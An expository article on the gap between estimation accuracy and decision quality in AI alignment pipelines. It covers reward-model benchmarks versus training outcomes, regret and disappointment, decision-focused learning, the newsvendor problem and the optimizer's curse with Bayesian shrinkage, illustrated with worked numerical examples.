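# Estimation accuracy versus decision quality in AI alignment pipelines

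## From estimates to decisions in an alignment pipeline

An alignment pipeline is the training and testing steps a developer uses to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that people find helpful and safe. Much of the pipeline relies on estimates of which of two answers people would prefer, whether a request is harmful, or how risky a finished model would be. A person or program then acts on the estimate, such as by changing the model, refusing the request or approving a release. More accurate estimates tend to lead to better actions, but there are exceptions, some of them large.

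*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the reward model with the higher benchmark score was less useful for training. Reward models assign scores to answers as estimates of their quality. On the benchmark, where most questions pair one good answer with three bad ones and guessing earns about 25, one reward model scored 72.9 and another 49.8. The researchers used each to train the same language model, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine skill tests. Its average rose to 54.5 with the higher-scoring reward model and to 60.2 with the lower-scoring one.

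The benchmark ranking held when the researchers left the language model unchanged and used the reward models only to pick one answer out of 16. The first reward model led to an average of 56.4 and the second to 48.0, on a different set of tests. By their analysis, the result in training depended on which model each reward model was built from. They had built the weaker one from the same language model that they went on to train, and the stronger one from a related model that had been trained differently. *R-Align* (2026) describes a similar case, in which two reward models had comparable benchmark results, but one led to steady improvement in the trained model and the other to a collapse.

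### Labels and reward models

The classic recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI established in 2022 with its model InstructGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three stages. First, the developer trains a base model to imitate good answers. This yields the initial policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Second, the developer collects comparisons between pairs of answers and fits a reward model to them; InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this. Third, the developer trains the policy to earn high scores from the reward model.

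The first estimate in this chain is the label on a comparison, which records what one labeler preferred and is used to estimate what users at large would prefer. The labeler can be a model. One of the data sets that Malik and colleagues used holds 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Each label decides which of two answers the reward model learns to score higher, so wrong labels harm the users whose preferences they misrepresent.

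To build the reward model, the developer usually takes a language model and adds a small output layer that produces a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, links these numbers to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that a labeler prefers A. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. Only the difference between the scores affects the probability, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. A reward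 model can therefore learn from preference data how answers compare, but not how good any of them is in absolute terms.

The score is a proxy reward, the quantity that training optimizes. The ground truth reward is the true quality that the score stands for, which nobody can observe directly. Experimenters often use a simulated ground truth, in which a second reward model replaces human judgment because it can easily score every output. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a public reward model called ArmoRM both to relabel the training comparisons and to grade the trained policies. This makes every error measurable, but only against ArmoRM's scores, so the results show agreement with people only to the extent that ArmoRM resembles them.

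A developer with several candidate reward models has to choose one, usually based on an estimate of its quality such as a benchmark score. The developer is also the first to be harmed by a bad choice, which wastes a training run.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy produces n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change. The estimates are the n scores, the decision is which answer to show, and a mistake affects only the user who asked the question.

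In policy gradient training, the policy answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. A flaw in the scores therefore becomes part of the model itself and affects every later user. Training also keeps changing the distribution of answers that the reward model has to judge. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that the policy moves progressively further from the data on which the reward model was trained, so the reward model must extrapolate. If training goes too far, the proxy reward rises while the ground truth reward stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

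To hold the policy near its starting point, developers commonly subtract a penalty and maximize

average score − β × KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from the initial one. It is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. If the initial policy gives two possible answers 50% each, and the trained policy gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4), or about 0.19. For an unchanged policy it is zero. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Malik and colleagues mostly used 0.05.

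Three algorithms recur in the experiments on this subject:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network to predict the reward, makes outputs that beat the prediction more probable, and cuts off updates that would change a probability too much at once.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) does without the second network: it samples several answers per prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others.
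- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also compares answers within a group, but typically keeps PPO's limit on updates and applies the KL penalty separately from the reward.

A third use of a reward model is to label data. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) explains that open-source groups usually cannot afford human feedback, and a reward model can supply the missing judgments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the policy on the resulting pairs of better and worse answers, without running a reward model during training. The estimate is a ranking of candidate answers, and the decision is which pairs enter the training data. As in policy gradient training, the users of the finished model bear the consequences of errors.

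Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this route from end to end. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models each scored all the answers. For every prompt, each reward model's top-scoring answer became the "chosen" one and an answer of randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each of the nine resulting data sets and collected 12,190 blind votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers. The original model was rated 1178. The best of the nine copies reached 1216, but four came out slightly below 1178. The margins of error overlap, so those four may be no worse than the original, but they showed no visible gain from the training.

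Developers now use learned reward models alongside automatic checks, such as comparing a final answer with a known solution or running unit tests on code. Lambert (November 2026 edition) describes recent recipes in which developers train separate specialists with extensive reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one model. The preference stage, where reward models are mostly used, remains for style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Some developers avoid reward models where they can. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers of the language model Mellum 2 did not train one because every prompt in the reinforcement learning stage could be checked by a program, and a reward model's noise might have swamped the training signal.

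Automatic checks do not remove the problem of estimation, though, because their results are also proxy rewards. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that checks in mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and can misread the final answer, while unit tests never cover everything a program might do.

### Evaluation and release

After training, the developer uses test scores, human votes or deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior to estimate how good and how dangerous the model is, then decides whether to release it. If the estimate is too favorable, the consequences fall on the public, including people who never use the model. If it is too severe, the developer loses revenue and would-be users go without the model.

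After release, every request requires the same kind of decision. A classifier estimates how likely the request is to be harmful, and the system refuses if the estimate exceeds a threshold and answers otherwise. A false alarm denies help to someone who asked in good faith, while a miss can harm someone outside the conversation.

### Regret and disappointment

Regret measures how bad a decision was, while disappointment measures how wrong the estimate behind it was. Regret is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen option. Disappointment is the estimated value of the chosen option minus its true value. In the invented example below, three reward models, X, Y and Z, score the same three outputs. For each model, the system keeps the output with the highest score.

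| | True value | Score from X | Score from Y | Score from Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Output B | 4 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Output C | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Output kept | | A | B | A |
| Regret | | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Disappointment | | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Reward model X scores every output 3 points too high, but the system still keeps the right one of the three. Comparisons could never expose this error, because a constant added to every score cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula. The error would do harm if the system showed users only answers worth at least 8, because output A, with a true value of 6, would score 9 and pass.

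Reward model Y, by contrast, gives the output that the system keeps exactly the right score, so checking that output against its score reveals no error. The loss comes from output A, which Y underrated and the user never sees. Monitoring only selected outputs can therefore reveal disappointment but not regret.

### Why accuracy became the standard measure

Neither quantity is easy to measure in practice, since both require the ground truth reward. Held-out accuracy is the share of labeled comparisons, not used in training, that a reward model ranks correctly. Measuring it requires only preference labels, which human annotators can supply, and Shang and colleagues consider this a main reason for its adoption. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports accuracies between 60% and 75% for small reward models in one standard pipeline, compared with 50% for random guessing.

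Cost is another reason to score reward models on a fixed set of answers. The decisive test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and evaluate the result, but Frick and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive, and they limited their own experiment to nine reward models for that reason. Scoring fixed answers requires no policy training, so Malik and colleagues could run more than 100 reward models through their benchmark, while they ran PPO with only 17.

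Accuracy also gives each reward model a single score that is the same for every user, whatever policy they plan to train, so it suits public rankings. Razin and colleagues call it a "natural yardstick" because a reward model that ranks answers correctly is more likely to increase the ground truth reward when a policy is trained to maximize the model's scores.

Researchers knew early that accuracy measures the reward model, which is an intermediate product. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls accuracy the more direct measure of how well a model has learned preferences, but adds that the goal is a good policy, which often doesn't require perfect accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) still treated it as an open question whether accuracy on a fixed data set predicts the trained policy's performance.

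The invented example shows one reason for doubt. Reward models Y and Z each rank two of the three pairs correctly, so both are 67% accurate. Y misranks the two best outputs, which loses 2 points of true value. Z misranks the two worst, which makes no difference because the system would have kept neither.

The source of the compared answers also matters. Benchmarks mostly contain off-policy answers, which come from sources other than the policy the developer wants to train. During policy gradient training, the reward model scores on-policy answers, which the policy has just produced. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on off-policy answers may mislead when the two kinds differ substantially.

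## How prediction error turns into decision loss

Statistical decision theory is the general account of how to act on uncertain estimates. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s and published its full form in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). He judged a statistical method by the losses that follow from acting on its results.

The theory starts with a set of possible states of the world, a set of available actions, and a loss L(s, a) for taking action a when the true state is s. A decision rule d turns data into an action. The risk of the rule is its average loss over the data sets that a given state could produce:

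R(s, d) = average of L(s, d(data)) when the true state is s

Risk alone rarely determines which rule to use, because the true state is unknown and a rule that does better in one state may do worse in another. Wald often compared rules by their risk in the least favorable state. The alternative is to give each state a probability, an approach Leonard Savage derived from requirements for consistent choice in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). A person who meets these requirements acts as if they had assigned probabilities to states and utilities to outcomes, then chosen the action with the highest expected utility. The action with the lowest expected loss, given the data, is called the Bayes action. In machine learning, "risk" usually means the average loss over all the cases a model will meet, so it also averages over states.

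A plug-in rule replaces the probabilities with a single estimate and picks the action that would be best if the estimate were true. Suppose a user asks an assistant how to repair a program, and there is a 70% chance that the user has the newest version. A quick command is worth 10 on the newest version but −20 on older ones, where it deletes files. A slower method is worth 7 on the newest version and 5 on older ones. The best guess is that the user has the newest version, so the plug-in rule picks the quick command. Its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, while the slower method's is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.4. The slower method is therefore the Bayes action, even though the plug-in rule used the best available guess about the version.

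The shortcut does no harm if the system estimates the right quantity. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026), a tutorial, shows that when the loss from a decision is linear in the unknown quantities, the decision maker needs only their expected values. Picking one answer from a list meets this condition. If the assistant estimates the expected value of each answer (1 and 6.4) instead of guessing the user's version, choosing the answer with the higher value gives the Bayes action. Reward models score answers directly, so the same result applies to them to the extent that their scores follow expected quality.

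The condition fails when a system multiplies uncertain quantities. Suppose an option's value is the product of two scores that are either both 0 or both 10, with equal chances. Each score averages 5, so multiplying the averages gives 25, but the true expected value is 50. A system that uses the averages would wrongly prefer a guaranteed 30. In *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods*, Smet (2025) reviews a result by Cameron and colleagues showing that when correlated quantities combine nonlinearly, plugging in their averages can cause an arbitrarily large loss, even if the averages are exactly right.

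### How much an error can cost

Suppose that a system picks the option with the highest estimate, and that every estimate is within e of the option's true value. Then the chosen option is at most 2e worse than the best one. To see why, write v for true values and u for estimates, and let b be the best option and k the chosen one. The regret splits into three parts:

v(b) − v(k) = [v(b) − u(b)] + [u(b) − u(k)] + [u(k) − v(k)]

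The first and last parts are estimation errors, so each is at most e. The middle part is zero or negative because k has the highest estimate. So the sum is at most 2e.

Liu proves a more general version in a similar way. For any decision problem with linear costs, the decision loss is at most the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the chosen decision and the best one. When the system picks a single option, and e is the largest error on any option, a wrong choice is at distance 2 from the best one, so the loss is at most 2e.

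No tighter bound holds without further assumptions. Suppose two options have true values of 10 and 8.01 and estimated values of 9 and 9.01. Both estimates are within 1 of the truth, but the system picks the second option and loses 1.99.

The guarantee also requires accuracy on every option, while test results are usually averages. A reward model that scores 15 of 16 answers exactly right and overrates the last one by 8 points has an average error of only 0.5, but the system can lose almost 8 points by choosing the overrated answer. Choosing the highest-scoring option also tends to favor overrated ones, a bias known as the optimizer's curse.

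The converse of the guarantee is false, because every decision can be perfect even when the estimates are far from the truth. Reward model X in the earlier example, which scored every output 3 points too high, would still have kept the best one if the error had been 3,000 points. Multiplying all the estimates by the same positive number also leaves the choice unchanged.

For a wrong option to be chosen, its error (estimate minus true value) must exceed the best option's error by at least the true gap between them. Errors can therefore change the decision only when that gap is small relative to the errors. If every estimate is within e of the true value and the highest estimate leads the next by more than 2e, the choice is certain to be right, and more precise estimates cannot improve it. Small errors may cause frequent mistakes, but each mistake loses little value because the options confused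 are close in value, so a large loss from a single choice requires a large error.

Standard methods collect more labels where predictions are most uncertain. Liu describes methods that instead collect them where the remaining uncertainty could change the decision, and stop once it no longer can. How much this saves depends on how often the leading options nearly tie. For preference labels, which are expensive, Liu advises prioritizing prompts on which plausible reward models would lead to different actions over those on which the models disagree only about the scale of the scores.

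### A better fit that picks the wrong route

Liu illustrates the gap between prediction and decision with a driver who chooses between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other varies with an observable feature x, such as weather or traffic. The driver should switch routes where the expected cost of the variable route crosses 1, at about x = 1. Liu fits a straight line by least squares, the standard method of minimizing squared errors, and this line puts the crossing at x = 4. Another line puts it in the right place despite having a much lower R-squared (the share of the variation in the data that a fit explains). A driver who relies on the least-squares line takes the wrong route whenever x is between 1 and 4.

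We can compute the losses using four invented trips. The least-squares line for them is 1.92 − 0.23x, which crosses 1 at x = 4. A flatter line, 1.1 − 0.1x, crosses 1 at x = 1.

| x | True cost of variable route | Least-squares forecast | Route taken | Loss | Flatter line's forecast | Route taken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.92 | Fixed | 0 | 1.1 | Fixed | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.46 | Fixed | 0.3 | 0.9 | Variable | 0 |
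| 6 | 0.5 | 0.54 | Variable | 0 | 0.5 | Variable | 0 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.08 | Variable | 0 | 0.3 | Variable | 0 |

The least-squares line has an R-squared of 0.69, against 0.35 for the flatter line, and less than half the squared error. Yet using it gives the driver a decision loss of 0.3 on the second trip, while using the flatter line gives none. The true costs fall steeply at first and then level off, so the least-squares line, which follows the steep fall, overestimates the costs just after it.

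The losses in the table are values of the Smart Predict-then-Optimize (SPO) loss, which Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, introduced as a way to measure decision loss. Let c be the true costs, ĉ the forecast costs, and w(ĉ) the decision that would be cheapest if the forecast were true. Then

SPO loss = true cost of w(ĉ) − lowest possible true cost

On the second trip, the least-squares forecast gives the fixed route the lowest predicted cost. The route's true cost is 1 and the lowest possible cost is 0.7, so the loss is 0.3. If a forecast makes several decisions look equally good, Elmachtoub and Grigas calculate the loss using the one with the highest true cost. Otherwise a model could achieve zero loss by forecasting zero for every cost, which would make every decision look optimal.

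The loss compares each decision with the best one in hindsight, so even a perfect forecast of the average can have a positive loss. If the variable route costs 0 or 1.8 with equal chances, its average of 0.9 makes it a better choice than the other route, which costs 1. A driver who knew each day's cost in advance would take the variable route only on the days it costs 0, for an average of 0.5. The difference of 0.4 is the loss from not knowing each day's cost. Liu shows that this part of the loss is the same for every forecast, so it cancels out when comparing two forecasting models on the same cases.

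Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that an ordinary count of classification errors is a special case of their loss, in which there are two possible choices and every wrong one incurs the same loss. Held-out accuracy therefore measures the quality of one kind of decision. It equals the average score per comparison of someone who picks between two answers and gets 1 point for a correct pick and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't measure how much worse the wrong answer is, or what happens when the system chooses among more than two answers.

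### Training on the decision loss

Decision-focused learning trains a prediction model to reduce decision loss instead of prediction error. Standard training algorithms cannot do this by directly minimizing the SPO loss on past data, because they make small changes to a model by following the slope of the loss. A small change in a forecast usually leaves the decision unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere, and the loss jumps where the decision changes.

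Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a substitute, SPO+, which is never lower than the SPO loss and has a slope that can be used for training. For a choice between two routes, SPO+ is zero when the forecast favors the cheaper route by at least half the true difference in cost, and it grows steadily as the forecast difference falls below that. They prove that minimizing SPO+ with full knowledge of the cost distribution also minimizes the SPO loss if the distribution meets certain conditions, including symmetry around its average.

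A model trained this way can be useless as a forecast. On the four trips, the line 1.75 − 0.45x has an SPO+ loss of zero and picks the right route every time, but it predicts a cost of −1.85 for the last trip, where the true cost is 0.3. Elmachtoub and Grigas found the same problem in their own two-route example, where the lines with no decision loss looked nothing like the data. They suggest that mixing the SPO loss with squared error would give more sensible lines. Anyone who also needs the forecast for another purpose, such as budgeting for the trips, has a reason to mix the two.

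"Smart 'Predict, then Optimize'" compared linear models trained with SPO+ and with least squares on simulated journeys across a 5 × 5 grid. The grid had 40 road segments, whose costs depended on five features. The true relationship between features and costs was a polynomial of degree 1, 2, 4, 6 or 8, and a linear model fitted worse as the degree rose. Each setting was simulated 50 times. At degrees 1 and 2 the two methods performed about equally well, with least squares slightly ahead when the data were noisy. At higher degrees, SPO+ generally produced the lowest-cost routes. With 5,000 training examples, however, a random forest (a flexible method that averages many decision trees) did about as well, even though its training did not take the routing problem into account. With enough data, a more flexible model can therefore be an alternative to a different training loss.

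The similarity between training data and target data does not always predict decision quality. *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?* (Rodriguez-Diaz, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which a model must pick the most useful of several resources. Two data sets were equally similar to the target data by a standard measure that compares features and labels. The model trained on one had zero regret on the target data, while the model trained on the other had a regret of nearly 4.

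### When a perfect average gives the wrong order

In the route example, a perfect forecast of the average cost would have led to the right choice. The newsvendor problem, a classic of operations research, shows that this is not always so. A seller must decide how many newspapers to order before knowing the demand. Each paper costs c to buy, and each sale missed for lack of stock costs p. Liu derives the best order:

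best order = the quantity that demand stays below with probability (p − c) / p

Suppose each newspaper costs the seller c = 1, each missed sale costs p = 10, and demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The seller should order 90, because (10 − 1) / 10 is 0.9. Ordering 90 costs 90 for the papers and an average of 5 in missed sales, or 95 in total. Ordering the average demand of 50 costs 50 plus an average of 125, or 175 in total. A seller who forecasts the average perfectly and orders that amount therefore loses an average of 80 more than one who orders 90.

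For a newspaper seller, an extra unsold paper wastes 1, while one paper too few loses 9. These losses are not linear in demand, so knowing average demand is not enough to choose the best order. The seller needs a particular quantile of the demand distribution, and should order the same amount for two customers with quite different demand patterns if they share that quantile. Asymmetric losses also matter when a classifier decides which requests to refuse.

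With a single product, forecasting the right quantile of demand solves the problem. Liu reports that this does not always work with several products, and Er and Liu constructed cases in which no single forecast of demand leads to the best order. In those cases, the decision maker needs an estimate of the whole distribution.

### Accurate forecasts and poor portfolios

Wang, Loke and Zuo (2026), in *Autocorrelated Optimize-via-Estimate*, measured both prediction error and regret in an investment problem. A fund manager chooses how much of each stock to hold, weighing expected returns against risk and trading costs. Trading costs fall as volume rises, and the only unknown is each stock's trading volume in the next period. Volumes are autocorrelated, so past volumes help predict the next one.

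The researchers modeled trading costs as proportional to exp(−Y), where Y is the logarithm of trading volume. Because this function is nonlinear, plugging in the average of Y does not give the average cost. If Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability, its average is 0 and exp(0) = 1, but the average of exp(−Y) is about 1.54. Using a perfect forecast of average Y would therefore understate average trading costs by about a third.

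The researchers compared two ways of using a forecast. In the point version, the manager treats a single predicted volume as certain. In the distribution version, the manager considers a range of possible volumes and minimizes the average cost across them. A random forest can serve both versions because the predictions of its individual trees can represent the possible volumes. The researchers also fitted a conventional time-series model and used its estimated distribution. They defined regret as the extra cost relative to an ideal decision maker with better information.

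The test on real data used four stocks and two-week trading volumes from 2010 to the start of 2019. LSTMs and RNNs are neural networks designed for sequences, and XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.

| Method | Version | Mean squared error | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Point | 0.23 | 0.03% |
| RNN | Point | 0.25 | 0.04% |
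| Random forest | Point | 0.44 | 1.89% |
| Random forest | Distribution | 0.44 | 0.02% |
| Time-series model | Distribution | 0.53 | 0.02% |
| XGBoost | Point | 1.36 | 327.82% |
| XGBoost | Distribution | 1.36 | 1.94% |

The LSTM was the most accurate model, but the random forest and the time-series model led to slightly lower regret despite having about twice its error. Wang and colleagues emphasize this reversal, though the difference in regret is only one hundredth of a percentage point, in a single test with four stocks. The two random forest rows are stronger evidence because the forest and its prediction error are the same in both, yet regret falls from 1.89% to 0.02% when the manager takes the spread of its predictions into account.

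The differences were larger in simulations, where the researchers drew 50 sets of true parameters and gave each method series of 25 periods. With ten stocks, the time-series model had a mean squared error of 59.56 and a regret of 0.41%, while the RNN had an error of 20.86 and a regret of 16.95%. The time-series model had an advantage because the data came from a process of exactly the form it assumed. In a further test with five stocks, the researchers generated data from more complex processes than the model allowed for. The RNN was more accurate in all four variants, but the time-series model's regret stayed below 1%, and no machine learning method got below 5%.

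Within each machine learning method, regret still tended to fall as prediction error fell. On the real data, the least accurate method, XGBoost, also had by far the highest regret in the point version. Accuracy was an unreliable way to rank methods mainly when they used their forecasts differently.

### When ordinary prediction wins

Whether to train on the decision loss depends on whether the model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters matches the process that generates the data. The straight line in the route example is misspecified, because no setting of its parameters matches that process.

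*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of fitting the same model. Estimate-then-optimize picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable, then finds the best decision under those parameters. The integrated method picks the parameters whose decisions would have had the lowest loss on the observed data.

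They prove that when the model is misspecified and data is unlimited, the integrated method's regret is no higher than that of estimate-then-optimize. Estimate-then-optimize converges to the parameters whose distribution is closest to the true one in KL divergence, while the integrated method converges to the parameters that produce the best decisions. Neither method's regret necessarily shrinks to zero. In the route example, a million more trips with the same pattern of costs would still leave the least-squares line crossing 1 at x = 4.

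For a well-specified model, the order reverses, and with enough data estimate-then-optimize has the smaller regret on average. Both methods' regrets shrink to zero in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations. In the large-sample limit, estimate-then-optimize is also no more likely than the integrated method to exceed any given level of regret. The proof assumes that costs vary smoothly with the decision and that the best parameters are unique. Under these assumptions, regret near the best decision grows with the square of the errors in the parameters. Estimate-then-optimize fits the parameters by maximum likelihood, and a classical theorem of statistics shows that no standard method estimates them more precisely in large samples.

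The plug-in approach can have a larger advantage in problems with linear costs, such as routing. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) prove in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that its regret in these problems can shrink at a significantly faster rate than the regret of methods trained on decision performance. They add that ordinary prediction models are easier to train and interpret.

Liu attributes the advantage to information that the decision loss discards. If the variable route cost 0.3 on one trip and 0.9 on another, it was better than the fixed route both times. Least squares also uses the difference between 0.3 and 0.9 to estimate the curve. This improves the estimate everywhere, including at the switching point, if the curve has the right shape, but can make the estimate less accurate at that point if the shape is wrong.

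Ordinary prediction is thus better when the model can represent the truth closely, or when data are too noisy or scarce for the decision loss to give a clear signal. In either case, it must predict what the decision requires, whether that is an average, a quantile or a whole distribution. Decision-focused learning is better when the model is too simple in ways that shift the decision, there are enough data to reveal this, and the decision problem is known in advance. The theorems describe the limit of large samples, so they cannot be used to work out how misspecified a model must be before decision-focused learning does better with a given amount of data. In the grid experiment, a relationship of degree 2 was not enough to make SPO+ clearly better.

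A reward model based on the Bradley-Terry formula gives each answer a single score, which can only approximate the preferences of people who rank the same answers differently. This misspecification is a reason to consider decision-focused training, but the SPO loss requires the true value of each option, and preference data record only which of two answers a labeler chose. The developer would also have to choose in advance which decision to train for, although the same reward model may be used to pick an answer, train a policy or label new data. An error that is harmless in one of these uses can be harmful in another.

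## The optimizer's curse: why the highest estimate disappoints

In a 2006 paper on decision analysis, James Smith and Robert Winkler coined the term "optimizer's curse" for the bias toward overrated options. In their typical case, analysts estimate the value of several investments, an executive approves the one with the highest estimate, and it earns less than the analysts predicted. Economists had already described a similar effect in auctions, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder for an oil field is often the one who most overestimated its value.

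### Why unbiased estimates still disappoint

An estimate is unbiased if its error would average zero over many repetitions. Smith and Winkler proved that even if every estimate is unbiased, the expected disappointment from choosing the highest one is never negative. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. As before, write v for true values and u for estimates, and let b be the truly best option and k the chosen one. Then

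u(k) − v(k) ≥ u(k) − v(b) ≥ u(b) − v(b)

The first step holds because no option is worth more than b, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than k. The error on the chosen option, k, is therefore at least as large as the error on the truly best option, b. The estimates do not affect which option is best, so the error on b averages zero and the average disappointment cannot be negative. It is positive if the estimates sometimes rank another option above b. This result does not require the errors to follow a particular distribution, be independent or be equally large.

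The three-part split of regret in the previous section also gives the exact size of the effect. With unbiased estimates, average disappointment equals average regret plus the average lead of the chosen option's estimate over the truly best option's estimate. Average regret therefore never exceeds average disappointment, but it can be much smaller. If all the options are worth the same, for example, regret is zero but average disappointment is still positive.

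### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each worth zero. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. If the errors had a standard deviation of 10, the expected disappointment would be 8.5.

More options make a large positive error more likely, so the expected disappointment grows from 0.56 standard deviations with two options to 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The growth slows because very large errors are rare. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post, quotes a textbook figure of about 2 standard deviations for 30 options.

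Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, and varied Δ. An error in the simulation made the paper understate the disappointment, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. When Δ is 1, the corrected disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original paper.

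| Gap between neighboring options (Δ) | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a gap of 1, the decision maker misses the best option 27% of the time and usually loses 1 as a result, so the average regret is about 0.3. Disappointment is highest at a gap of 0, where regret is zero, so a large disappointment is weak evidence of a bad decision.

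The expected disappointment also depends on how the errors are correlated. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each equally likely to be overestimated or underestimated by a fixed amount, say 1. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the expected disappointment is zero. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, and the disappointment is always 1. Smith and Winkler expect positive correlation to be more common in practice because estimates often share an input. For instance, analysts comparing ways to develop an oil field may use the same guess about how much oil it holds.

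### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the decision maker knew about the options' values before seeing the estimates. If the prior and the errors are both normal, and the errors are independent, the result is

shrunk estimate = prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)] × (estimate − prior mean)

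The prior variance measures how much true values differ between options, and the noise variance measures how much repeated estimates of the same option would differ. The noisier the estimate, the closer the formula moves it to the prior mean.

If the prior and the noise variance are right, choosing the option with the highest shrunk estimate leads to no disappointment on average. For any given true value, an unbiased estimate equals that value on average, but the decision maker knows the estimates and not the true values. A shrunk estimate is the average true value given the estimates. Since the choice depends only on those estimates, it provides no new information about the errors.

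When every estimate is equally noisy and the options share a prior, shrinkage improves the forecast but leaves the choice unchanged. With a prior mean of 0 and prior and noise variances of 1, estimates of 3, 2 and 1 become 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The order is the same, so regret does not change. The correction still matters if the decision maker then compares the winner with an option outside the list. If that option is known to be worth 2, the decision maker would choose the winner based on the raw estimate of 3 but the outside option based on the shrunk estimate of 1.5.

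When some estimates are noisier than others, the option with the lower estimate can be the better choice. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. One option has an estimate of 2 with a noise variance of 3, and another has an estimate of 1 with a noise variance of 0.25.

| | Estimate | Noise variance | Multiplier | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 | 3 | 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25 | 0.5 |
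| Option B | 1 | 0.25 | 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 0.8 |

Option A has twice the estimate, but B is the better choice.

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. The label on each box shows the number of coins inside plus an error, which is the difference between two dice rolls. The dice for the first box have one side, so its label of 50 is exact. The dice for the other nine boxes have 20 sides, and the labels range from 36 to 60, though each of the nine holds 45 coins. A person who takes the box marked 60 gets 15 coins fewer than its label shows and 5 fewer than the first box holds, so the curse causes a real loss as well as a false forecast.

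### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy because the decision maker may have no good source for the probability distributions it requires. The choice between options A and B in the example depends heavily on these distributions. A would come out ahead if the prior variance were above 2.5 instead of 1. It would also come out ahead if the prior mean were 1, which gives shrunk estimates of 1.25 for A and 1 for B. Two people who agree on the estimates and their noise can therefore disagree about the choice, and they cannot use the formula to determine whose prior is better.

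Sometimes we can estimate the prior from the options. The nine noisy labels in the box example average 48.6 and have a variance of about 71.5. The dice account for 66.5 of this, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes. The multiplier is 5 / 71.5, or 0.07, so the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, just below the certain 50. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model. It treats the true values as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. With only nine boxes, the variance estimate is crude, and the method assumes that the boxes are similar enough to share a distribution.

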